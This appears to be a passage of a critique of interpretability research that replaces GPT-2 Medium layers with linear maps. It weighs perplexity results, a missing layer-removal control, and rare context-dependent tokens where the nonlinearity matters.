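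Replacing many layers together raises perplexity more than the single-layer effects would predict. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of 12 middle layers raised perplexity by at most about 2.5 percent. If these effects multiplied, replacing all 12 would raise it by about 34 percent. The actual rise was 246 percent, and it was still 72 percent after brief further training.

Balogh also claims that the nonlinearity in some layers was harmful. Replacing four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones and training further lowered perplexity by 13.5 percent, but the same amount of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8 percent. A version that learned to mix the linear and original layers lowered it by 17.3 percent. These results suggest that the model can perform almost as well without the nonlinearity in these four layers, but not that removing it helps.

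Replacing a layer with a linear map at little loss in performance does not prove that the layer is nearly linear either, because a layer that adds little to the residual stream is easy to replace whatever it computes. Balogh did not compare the linear replacements with removing the layers, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Rare cases in which the nonlinearity matters are also easy to miss in the average. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5 percent. These cases depended on context, and lists of difficult words from one set of texts did not predict them in another. A linear summary could describe most of what such a layer does and still miss a rule like the one for negation, which matters only when two features occur together.
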